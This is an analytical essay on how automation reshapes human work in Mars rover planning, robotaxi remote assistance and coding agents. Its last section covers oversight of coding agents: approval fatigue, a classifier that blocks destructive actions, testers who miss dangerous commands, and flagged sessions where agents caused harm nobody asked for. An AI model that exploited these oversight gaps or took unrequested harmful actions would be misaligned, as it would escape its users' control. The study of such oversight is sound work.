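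Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. AutoNav was still steering, but it could pick paths only inside marked "keep-in zones". A signal takes about 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so most monitoring has to happen after the drive. The drivers could replay the second drive in an animation that shows the other paths the software considered. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes this as a way to understand why the software chose its path.

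Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports that JPL's engineers expect this method to halve the time spent planning routes. JPL's announcement doesn't include this estimate, and neither organisation has published the hours it is based on. It's also unclear whether the estimate includes the time spent preparing material for Claude, though that time would matter less with each further drive.

### Which jobs changed

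The table sorts the human work by what happened to it on those two drives.

| Human work | Kind of work | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a route from orbital images | Specialist work | Removed |
| Writing the drive commands | Specialist work | Reduced to corrections and the opening stretch |
| Judging the ground from the rover's own images | Specialist work | Unchanged |
| Choosing scientific targets | Tasking | Unchanged |
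| Setting limits on where and how the rover may drive | Tasking | Unchanged |
| Simulating, reviewing and approving the plan | Oversight | Unchanged |
| Studying how the drive went | Monitoring | Unchanged |
| Interpreting the images and samples | Use of output | Unchanged |
| Looking after the motors, arm, drill and software | Other remaining work | Unchanged |

The engineers also had a new task, which was to assemble what Claude needed to know.

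This fits the specialist-work account well, because a machine took over most of one skilled job while people still chose the destination and used the results. Trying the arrangement took little extra work because JPL already simulates and reviews the plans its own drivers write. In terms of the cost inequality, JPL was already doing most of the verification, so any time saved on drafting was close to a net saving.

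Any comparison with human planners has to include their mistakes. In 2009, Spirit drove into a sand trap and never moved again. In 2024, Perseverance's planners expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before, but the surface was so loose that many drives stopped early. An AI working from orbital images might well have made the same mistake, and a simulation set up with firmer ground might well have predicted an easy climb too.

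Faster planning would probably increase the amount of driving before it reduced the number of drivers. Anthropic expects the time saved to go into extra drives and more scientific data, much as the Air Force used its drones to fly more hours. The benefit could be greatest when the team plans several days at once. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, writes in a mission update that a three-day drive needs three times as many path segments and terrain evaluations, all within one planning day. The planners also have to account for uncertainty about exactly where each autonomous drive will end.

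JPL's staff numbers alone cannot show whether automation such as Claude or AutoNav saves labour, because people have left for other reasons. Maimone and colleagues report that between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the robotic operations team, which has had up to 60 engineers. They left because of layoffs, budget cuts, a change in remote-work rules, and other jobs or study. JPL replaced only 40% of them because of budget cuts.

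JPL does not appear to have announced a third drive planned by AI. In August 2026, Loupia said NASA was still testing the method, and in October JPL wrote that AutoNav steers between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". The team may have used the method without publicising it. But if it halves the planning time, a team this short of staff had good reason to adopt it quickly, so ten months without any sign of routine use is weak evidence against the idea that cost alone determines whether planning is automated.

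### Trust, responsibility and the price of a rover

The delay fits Bradshaw and colleagues' account of the early Mars rovers, their example of a competent machine kept under tight control. They say NASA didn't fully trust the rovers, so it had "a sizeable team of engineers" direct them closely. They also say that only people are held responsible for what happens, and only people decide how much authority to give a machine. On this view, trust and responsibility limit a rover's self-directedness before its competence does, so a cheaper or better planner would not necessarily change that.

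Some evidence suggests that Mars rovers could have done more on their own than their operators allowed. Spirit and Opportunity had a mode for selecting their own targets of interest, but *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* (Biesiadecki and Maimone, 2006) described it as "largely underused". On Perseverance, JPL at first forbade AutoNav to climb slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. The limit caused little trouble for three years. From March to May 2024, however, AutoNav could find no permitted path through steeper and rockier ground, and the drivers guided the rover by hand for two months. JPL later raised the limit after simulations indicated that this would not harm overall performance, which suggests that the original limit was stricter than necessary. The engineers also improved the software, though, so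 distrust doesn't account for the whole delay in raising it.

Distrust explains less of the jump from 5% to more than 90%. Perseverance has a second computer that processes images in milliseconds, so it can analyse the ground while moving. Verma and colleagues write that the team often chooses autonomous driving because it is about as fast as following a path sent from Earth. That reason is about time, and it implies that slow computers had made autonomous driving take longer on the older rovers. The size of the team isn't a good measure of distrust either, since many of its engineers look after the arm, the drill and the motors, which would need attention however well the rover drove.

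The possible loss of a rover arguably belongs in Bradshaw and colleagues' cost calculation, and they come close to granting this when they trace NASA's caution to the high cost of failure. JPL is also more careful when more is at stake. Over ten years, engineers sent the older Curiosity rover 13 small software fixes called hot patches, about one every nine months, while Perseverance has received one every 30 months. Maimone and colleagues attribute this partly to a more cautious attitude to risk, because NASA required Perseverance to be still working when a future lander came to collect its samples. The engineers reasoned similarly about the rock that turned under the drill, accepting the risk of a lost day when they would not have accepted a risk to the rover.

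But someone still has to estimate the risk. Suppose that losing the rover would cost $2 billion and that an AI planner saves $5,000 per drive. The planner is worth using only if it raises the chance of losing the rover by less than 1 in 400,000 per drive. To show this from experience alone, JPL would need more than a million AI-planned drives without a loss, and it has completed two. People had also corrected the plans for those two drives, so they are weak evidence of how Claude would do without review. For failures this rare and expensive, the expected loss in the inequality is mostly a judgement about how far to trust the machine, and two careful engineers could disagree about it by a factor of a hundred.

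JPL can build some of that trust through simulations and tests, but these require staff and equipment. In August 2025, Perseverance began using new driving software with some features switched off because engineers had not finished testing them. They had taken motors out of the test rover on Earth for another experiment, and the team was short of people. A staff shortage makes automation more attractive but leaves fewer people to show that it is safe. This work can count as part of the machine's cost in the cost inequality, and it may explain why a promising method goes unused for months.

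Responsibility is harder to quantify. Before JPL sends a major software release to Mars, named approvers must accept it at a review. They are personally answerable if the change loses the rover, but the whole project benefits from the hours it saves. They could therefore demand more checking than NASA's own costs justify, and an inequality that treats NASA as a single decision-maker would not account for this. None of the published accounts shows that this held back AI route planning. Responsibility alone would not require a large team either, because a few people could approve a route that a machine had drafted and tested, provided they had good reason to trust the tests.

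## Robotaxis and their remote assistants

A robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, can get advice from a person in seconds, while a rover in trouble on Mars has to wait at least eight minutes. A robotaxi operator can therefore keep a few people on call for a whole fleet instead of planning every drive in advance. These people usually provide remote assistance, which means they respond to a vehicle's request for help or suggest a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the distant person controls the vehicle. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, a driverless-truck company, led work on an industry standard that separates the two. Under that standard, an assistant can offer information or advice, but only the vehicle's own system determines how to act on it safely.

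### How a Waymo gets help

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), if a car approaches roadworks where it is unclear which of two lanes the traffic cones close, its software can ask a human agent to confirm. The car stays in control while it waits, keeps reacting to what its sensors detect, and usually resolves the problem before anybody replies.

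Waymo gave more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how they use remote staff. A dispatching system sends each question to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of request. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led to the question. The agent usually replies within seconds, then returns to a common pool and takes the next question from any car in the fleet.

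In the simplest requests, an agent checks whether the car is empty or clean. On the road, an agent can answer a factual question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a path for it. In an example from Waymo, a car faced a truck on a narrow, blocked street. The software normally keeps out of private driveways, but an agent guided the car to make extra room so that the truck could get past.

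The software checks each suggestion against the car's current surroundings and can reject or delay it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before following a suggested path. If the car finds no safe way forward, it stops, and a roadside crew may have to drive it away.

A senior group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, the police and towing. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan phoned 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo during a shooting in Austin. He climbed into the front seat and, while in contact with the company, took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and get the car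 into a parking garage.

### Tesla's operators can drive the car

Tesla's remote operators also work through a queue of requests and give advice. They can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems or change its destination. If everything else fails, an operator can take direct control. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, the car must be going no faster than 2 mph when the operator takes over and cannot exceed 10 mph afterwards. Tesla's reason for allowing direct control is that the car would otherwise have to wait for an employee or a first responder to reach it.

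The low speed matters because the operator always sees the road after a slight delay. According to research that Markey's office cites, a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4.7 metres at 35 mph.

Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving. But it has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. The two companies therefore differ more in how much they rely on staff to move cars remotely than in what those staff could do, though an operator who can steer freely at 10 mph has far more control than a Waymo agent.

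Tesla told Markey that its robotaxi service had been fully autonomous since June 2025, but when the service began carrying passengers in Austin that month, an employee rode in the car to watch the driving. More than a year later, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the fleet appeared to be operating without supervision. In September, Tesla put its total at a million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Waymo's fleet covers that distance in less than two days. "Unsupervised" seems to mean that no employee rides in the car, because Tesla also told Markey that it would keep expanding its remote staff.

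That staff may become more important as robotaxis lose their manual controls. Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) describes a two-seat Tesla with no steering wheel or pedals, which already works as a robotaxi in some US cities. The police officer who drove the Waymo away in Austin could not have done so with this car.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

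Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 agent-hours a week, or roughly 300 full-time jobs.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per agent on duty | 3,000 ÷ 70 | 43 |
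| Agent time per ride | 11,760 hours ÷ 400,000 rides | 1.8 minutes |
| Distance per agent-hour | 4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 hours | 340 miles |

The first result makes the technology look better than it is, because the 3,000 cars include those that are charging, parked or under repair. If cars in motion average 15 to 20 mph, about 1,200 to 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 17 to 23 per agent. The fleet drives about ten miles for each ride, including empty stretches, which would take a human driver 30 to 40 minutes. The 1.8 minutes of agent time is still a small fraction of that, and it is an upper limit on the help a typical ride receives, since it includes the time agents spend waiting for requests.

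By October, Waymo had grown to 4,000 vehicles, and it planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It gave 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo does not appear to have published a newer number of agents. At February's ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 agents on duty, but Waymo expects to need fewer because it says software improvements keep reducing the number of requests per mile.

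### Why so many people wait for so few questions

The transport researcher Noah Goodall estimated that an automated vehicle might need one five-minute session of remote help every 397 hours. At that rate, one operator could handle about 4,800 vehicles on average (397 hours divided by five minutes), whereas Waymo had one agent for every 43 vehicles.

Part of the difference comes from chance. An operator with exactly 4,800 vehicles would have no spare time, so whenever two requests came close together, a backlog would form that the operator could never reliably clear. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for one operator when requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length:

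average wait = average length of a request × *u*/(1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of time the operator is busy. With five-minute requests, the average wait is 5 minutes if the operator is busy half the time and 45 minutes if the operator is busy 90% of the time. A company that wants answers within seconds has to pay people to be idle.

But chance alone explains little of the gap. Under the same assumptions, four operators sharing those 4,800 vehicles would answer about 98% of requests immediately. Random demand is easier to handle in a large pool because when one car needs help, the others usually don't.

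The remaining reasons are more specific to the service. Waymo's cars probably send requests much more often than Goodall assumed, because the software may send one even when it could proceed confidently. Agents also do other work, such as looking for litter or dealing with the police. They are certified for particular tasks, so an agent trained only in cleanliness checks can't draw a path around a fallen tree. Demand varies over the day. Waymo also runs four centres, two of them in the Philippines, so that the others can take over if one fails.

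The main reason may be that a single event can leave many cars needing help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes asked an agent for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike and agents fell behind. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the cars had coped with the early stages and that the trouble grew as the power cut lasted into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

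If all 70 agents are free to help and each request takes half a minute, they can clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, a car that sends a new request will wait more than four minutes for an answer, possibly in the middle of a junction. Doubling the staff would prevent this backlog, but on an ordinary day most of the extra people would have nothing to do.

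City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the same car could have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that, in at least one case, emergency staff waited 53 minutes to get through.

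Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that management could have failed by using a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than the shortage of agents would alone. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so agents would have needed to free them in the right order, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

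Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation checks, which it had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small. It is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better training for hotline staff and a way to rank urgent problems. Removing checks should reduce jams, but the checks were there to catch possible mistakes by the software.

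### The rest of the workforce and the cost of a ride

Remote agents do only a small part of the remaining human work. Waymo told Markey that its operations also employ mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards, depot managers, and professional drivers who test the technology. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker about what passengers leave on the back seat, which includes human faeces and apparently worse things. An undated Waymo help page describes roadside crews who reach a stranded passenger within a few minutes and drive the car to its destination.

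A ride-hailing driver already does much of this work alone, typically cleaning the car, refueling it, taking it for repairs and noticing when a passenger has left a phone behind. Without a driver, other people have to do these tasks. In the journal *Systems Engineering* (2026), Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston study how the tasks are regrouped into new jobs.

Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, writing in *Transport Policy* (2024), modelled the frontline workforce of a robotaxi service and estimated that it has 57% to 76% fewer jobs than that of a service with a driver in each car. A ratio of 43 vehicles per remote agent would suggest a cut of about 98%, but only if those agents were the only staff.

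The ratio is also a poor guide to the cost of a ride. Even if every agent cost Waymo $40 an hour, which is probably too high for the half who work in the Philippines, 1.8 minutes of an agent's time would cost only about $1.20. The vehicles, depots and cleaning could easily cost more. So could empty driving, since Hubbard found that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles in California without a passenger. A human driver also covers some distance between fares, but each empty mile still adds wear to an expensive car.

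Waymo has not published its cost per ride. Fares are a poor substitute, because a company may charge less than its costs to attract customers, or more than its rivals if passengers like the service. In spring 2025, the price-comparison firm Obi found that Waymo rides in San Francisco averaged $20.43, against $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Passengers were evidently willing to pay extra, but those prices are old and don't show whether Waymo's costs were higher or lower than a driver's.

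Other evidence is indirect. Waymo raised $5 billion of debt in October 2026 and will spend some of it on the larger fleet, which suggests that lenders expect the business to make money eventually. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis that found ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. This is consistent with robotaxis taking their customers, but a change in demand or in the number of drivers could have a similar effect.

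The cost inequality therefore can't yet be checked for robotaxis. The specialist-work account predicts that human work per ride should fall if the service is to last, and the intervention rate would be the most useful number for testing this.

### What seven companies would not disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their vehicles need remote help. None gave a rate, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. His office considers the figure essential for judging how autonomous the vehicles are.

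Waymo's figures of 70 agents and 4 million miles a week don't show how often its cars get help. Assuming a request takes an agent half a minute, the cars get help about once every 6 miles if agents are busy half the time, and about once every 57 miles if they are busy only 5% of the time.

The companies gave several reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request remote assistance. Waymo and Tesla said the figures would reveal trade secrets to competitors. May Mobility added that its rate changes quickly and that companies have no standard way to measure it, so a comparison could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy. Waymo also argued that the number of requests is not a meaningful measure of performance, because its software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent replies.

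Waymo is right that a count of every request would make its cars look more dependent than they are. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which a person changes the vehicle's plan, which would correct for this problem, and Waymo withheld that figure too. At a hearing in San Francisco on 2 March 2026, it also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles in operation, although two weeks earlier it had published a rough number of agents and the size of its fleet.

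Motional came closest to showing a trend. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions helped a car get around an unusual stationary obstacle, and by 2026 about 6% did. This suggests that its software learned to do one kind of work that people had been doing. The percentages don't show whether the total amount of help fell, because the number of sessions may have grown.

The companies were more open about how long a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the person.

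| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 for US centres, 250 for centres abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to agent, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

Markey's office treats this variation as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold, and criticises Waymo for the longer delay to the Philippines. Waymo replies that its agents don't help with split-second decisions such as avoiding a collision, which the car handles alone. If an answer takes several seconds to compose, another tenth of a second should rarely matter. Markey's office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving, dangerous. Tesla's gap in the table is more worrying, because Tesla is the company whose staff may drive the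 cars remotely.

Waymo was also the only company with remote staff outside the US, and those agents need a Philippine driving licence instead of an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local US road rules. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American test, because road rules vary by place. This seems more serious than the delay, since some of the agents' answers depend on knowing what a sign or signal means.

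### Wrong advice about a school bus

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would disregard dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin casts doubt on this. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo met a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out on the morning of 12 January 2026. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for such a bus, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to do so. Its software then prompted a remote agent to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were extended.

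Nobody crashed, and five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. These preliminary findings weaken one of the explanations raised by Markey's office, which asked whether the agent had a US driving licence or a slow connection. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, and the NTSB has not reported a delay. A person at one of Waymo's American centres seems to have given the wrong answer.

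The incident shows a limit to the car's ability to reject bad advice. When an agent suggests a path, the software can check it against the positions of nearby cars and cyclists, and reject it if they conflict. But the software requests help interpreting a flashing light because its own reading is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Remote assistance is both most useful and most dangerous in such cases. An intervention can introduce an error as well as remove one, so the cost inequality needs a term for introduced errors.

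Most of the other reported violations may have had a different cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software fix that it had finished installing the month before. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. The agency hasn't yet determined why, so it's unclear how many involved bad advice and how many happened because the software alone failed.

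### Rules that require a person

US federal law sets no general standards for remote assistants. California sets training requirements for them, and Zoox must also meet conditions on training and reporting under a federal exemption for its vehicles. After the San Francisco power cut, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, saw a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

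Some other countries define the human role more closely. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch off a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it, but does not have to watch it continuously. This is more specific than the EU's general duty of human oversight because it creates a job with particular powers. China's transport ministry issued guidelines in 2023 that call for at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis.

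A ratio like China's would raise Waymo's costs considerably. Waymo would need 400 to 530 people on duty instead of 70, even counting only the 1,200 to 1,600 cars that are probably moving at any moment. It could not reduce that number by improving its software until the government changed the rule. But a fixed ratio guarantees spare people for an emergency, which a company might otherwise be reluctant to pay for. It could also fit how some Chinese companies operate. The transport newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving, which takes far more of an operator's attention than answering a question.

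Unlike a ratio, the German rule addresses the power to intervene. An ordinary Waymo agent has little oversight in this sense. Waymo says its agents do not continuously watch the cars, and a car's software can overrule an agent. The company has more oversight of the fleet as a whole. During the power cut, it suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and return to their depots in groups.

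### Is a car that needs help autonomous?

Markey's office argues that if people frequently help these cars, the cars still rely heavily on human intervention and the companies' claims of autonomy are exaggerated. The companies' secrecy strengthens this argument. But occasional help alone doesn't settle whether a car is autonomous, because human drivers get help too. Truck drivers are still the ones driving when dispatchers advise them about a closed road, and Aurora compares its remote staff to those dispatchers.

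A better test is what a vehicle does when no help comes. A truck driver who can't reach the dispatcher will still get the truck out of the junction. Smith uses this test to distinguish two levels in the industry's engineering standard. A level 4 vehicle does all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions and handles its own failures, while a level 3 vehicle may need a person to take over. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches a safe place while it waits for help, Smith would call it level 4. If it pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

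By this test, Waymo's cars are self-sufficient in some situations but not in others. On an ordinary day they drive millions of miles with very little human time per ride, and can pull over safely if they lose their connection. In the power cut, many correctly crossed junctions where the traffic lights were out, but others stopped in traffic until a remote assistant answered. The cars that stopped were not self-sufficient in those conditions, even though nobody else was driving them. This fits Scharre's view that a machine is autonomous only with respect to a particular function, and suggests that the conditions should be specified as well.

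On the specialist-work account, the objection would be about cost. A robotaxi can need help and still replace a driver, provided that help and all other human work cost less than the driver did. At under two minutes of agent time per ride, remote assistance alone doesn't come close to cancelling the saving from removing the driver. If the withheld intervention rates were high, that would be evidence that people still contribute a lot of skilled judgement, but Waymo's total number of agents already limits what that judgement can cost.

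The calculation should include people the company does not pay. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising automated vehicles. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders worldwide to deal with its cars, and at the March hearing its representatives agreed with city officials that removing disabled cars depended too much on first responders. Small delivery robots get similar help on pavements. Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, in *With a Little Help of Humans* (2022), studied passers-by in Tallinn who stopped to free robots stuck in the snow. Such help takes a passer-by only a minute, but the firefighters whom a stalled Waymo blocked were on their way to a fire, and the city bore the consequences.

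## Coding agents: how people assign, watch and check the work

None of the robotaxi companies would disclose how often their vehicles need help, but Anthropic has published similar figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, edits programs and runs commands to reach a goal a person sets. Programming is a favourable case for the specialist-work account, because programmers are well paid and a computer can test much of their code.

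### One working session

Suppose a developer wants an online shop to reject expired discount codes. She types the request, tells the agent to leave the payment system alone, and chooses which actions it may take without asking her. The agent reads the relevant files and proposes a plan, which she accepts with one change. It edits the code, runs the shop's tests, finds that one fails and corrects its mistake. Then it stops to ask whether a code expires at midnight in the customer's time zone or the shop's. Later she sees it rewriting an unrelated file, interrupts it and tells it to undo the edit.

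The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add a change to the shared code. Automated tests run again and a reviewer comments. An agent can also do much of the follow-up. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), an agent commonly handles failed tests, reviewers' comments and conflicts with other people's changes on Anthropic's Claude Code team. Finally, somebody approves the change and merges it.

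The request, the ban on touching payments and the permissions are all part of tasking. Watching and interrupting are oversight, and merging is the first use of the output.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person wrote about four prompts, and each led to around ten actions. An AI classifier identified the decisions in each session and labelled who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which concern what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Planning decisions include what counts as finished, and Claude made nearly a third of them, so people had already handed over some of the tasking.

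The study also suggests that the agent replaces coding skill more than understanding of the problem. In sessions that produced code, people in each of the ten largest occupations succeeded at rates within seven percentage points of software workers, counting only successes with hard evidence such as passing tests. Apparent novices at a task succeeded by that standard in 15% of sessions, and people with intermediate knowledge or better in 28% to 33%. However, the classifier inferred expertise partly from whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

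### How long people leave an agent alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. The API data covered a wider range of uses, but only as single actions that they could not link together. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the material themselves, so Claude classified it.

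Anthropic measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The duration that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to narrower work tasks may explain the drop.

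Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The specialist-work account predicts this kind of fall. But the intervention figure covers all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, and these users worked for the company that makes the tool.

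Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence is a comparison with an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison cannot measure the gap, because METR's figure is how long a person would need, and an agent might finish the same task in a fraction of the time.

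The steady growth of the longest stretches is better evidence, because if ability alone had set the limit, the figure should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a better model. Growing trust would explain the smooth rise, but so would more ambitious projects or gradual improvements to the product. Users may also have good reason to limit how long an agent works unchecked. If it misunderstands the request in the first minute, a person who checks after ten minutes loses much less work than one who checks after an hour.

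Claude also pauses its own runs to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops offered a choice between approaches and another 13% clarified a vague request, so nearly half helped finish specifying the task. Another 11% sought approval for an action. People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). Nobody knows how many of Claude's questions were necessary, or how often it should have asked but did not.

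### Approving each step and watching in order to intervene

New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These users had changed their method of oversight. With step-by-step approval, the agent waits for a person to agree before it acts, whereas with intervention it carries on unless a person stops it. Approval can prevent damage that would take only an instant, such as deleting a database, but only if the person reads each request properly. Intervention lets people save their attention for moments when something looks wrong, but they have to notice in time.

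Some of the shift may come from Claude Code's default at the time, which was to ask for approval, so beginners worked that way without choosing to. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks that need more correction. On the API, people seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which have more steps to approve. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of API actions were irreversible, but at that rate a run of 500 actions would include four.

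Newer figures suggest that step-by-step approval protects people less than it appears to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans Claude offers them. Users who approve so many requests may not be careless, since most commands are harmless. To test whether users notice dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

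| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so requiring their approval as well as the classifier's would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its product.

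In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

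On these figures, a person who has approved fifty requests still has the authority to stop the agent but very little practical ability to do so. The same person may oversee the agent quite well by rejecting a bad plan. For high-stakes changes to systems already in use, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

### Does the checking move or disappear?

Several theorists argue that human effort shifts to other points in the work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) starts from Thomas Sheridan's list of a supervisor's five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The paper argues that watching every action would defeat the purpose of delegating, so supervisors have to do more planning and teaching beforehand and more learning afterwards. Its example is an agent that answers a research leader's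 email. She writes the agent's rules, including when it must hand a message over to her, then inspects the records and revises the rules.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) similarly claim in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that verification "does not disappear" but moves into permissions, records, stopping points, tests and arrangements for repair. They warn that a perfect record is little help if a person reads it after the damage is done. They searched 63 public papers and documents about agents for clear descriptions of these controls. Of these, 40 described how the agent uses its tools and 37 described how the system records its actions. Only 6 made clear where somebody or something could stop the agent, 4 described an independent check of the result, and 2 described recovery from a mistake.

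Shi and DiFranzo stress that those counts cover what developers publish, and a company may have controls it does not describe. The audit therefore can't show whether checking now happens elsewhere or has stopped.

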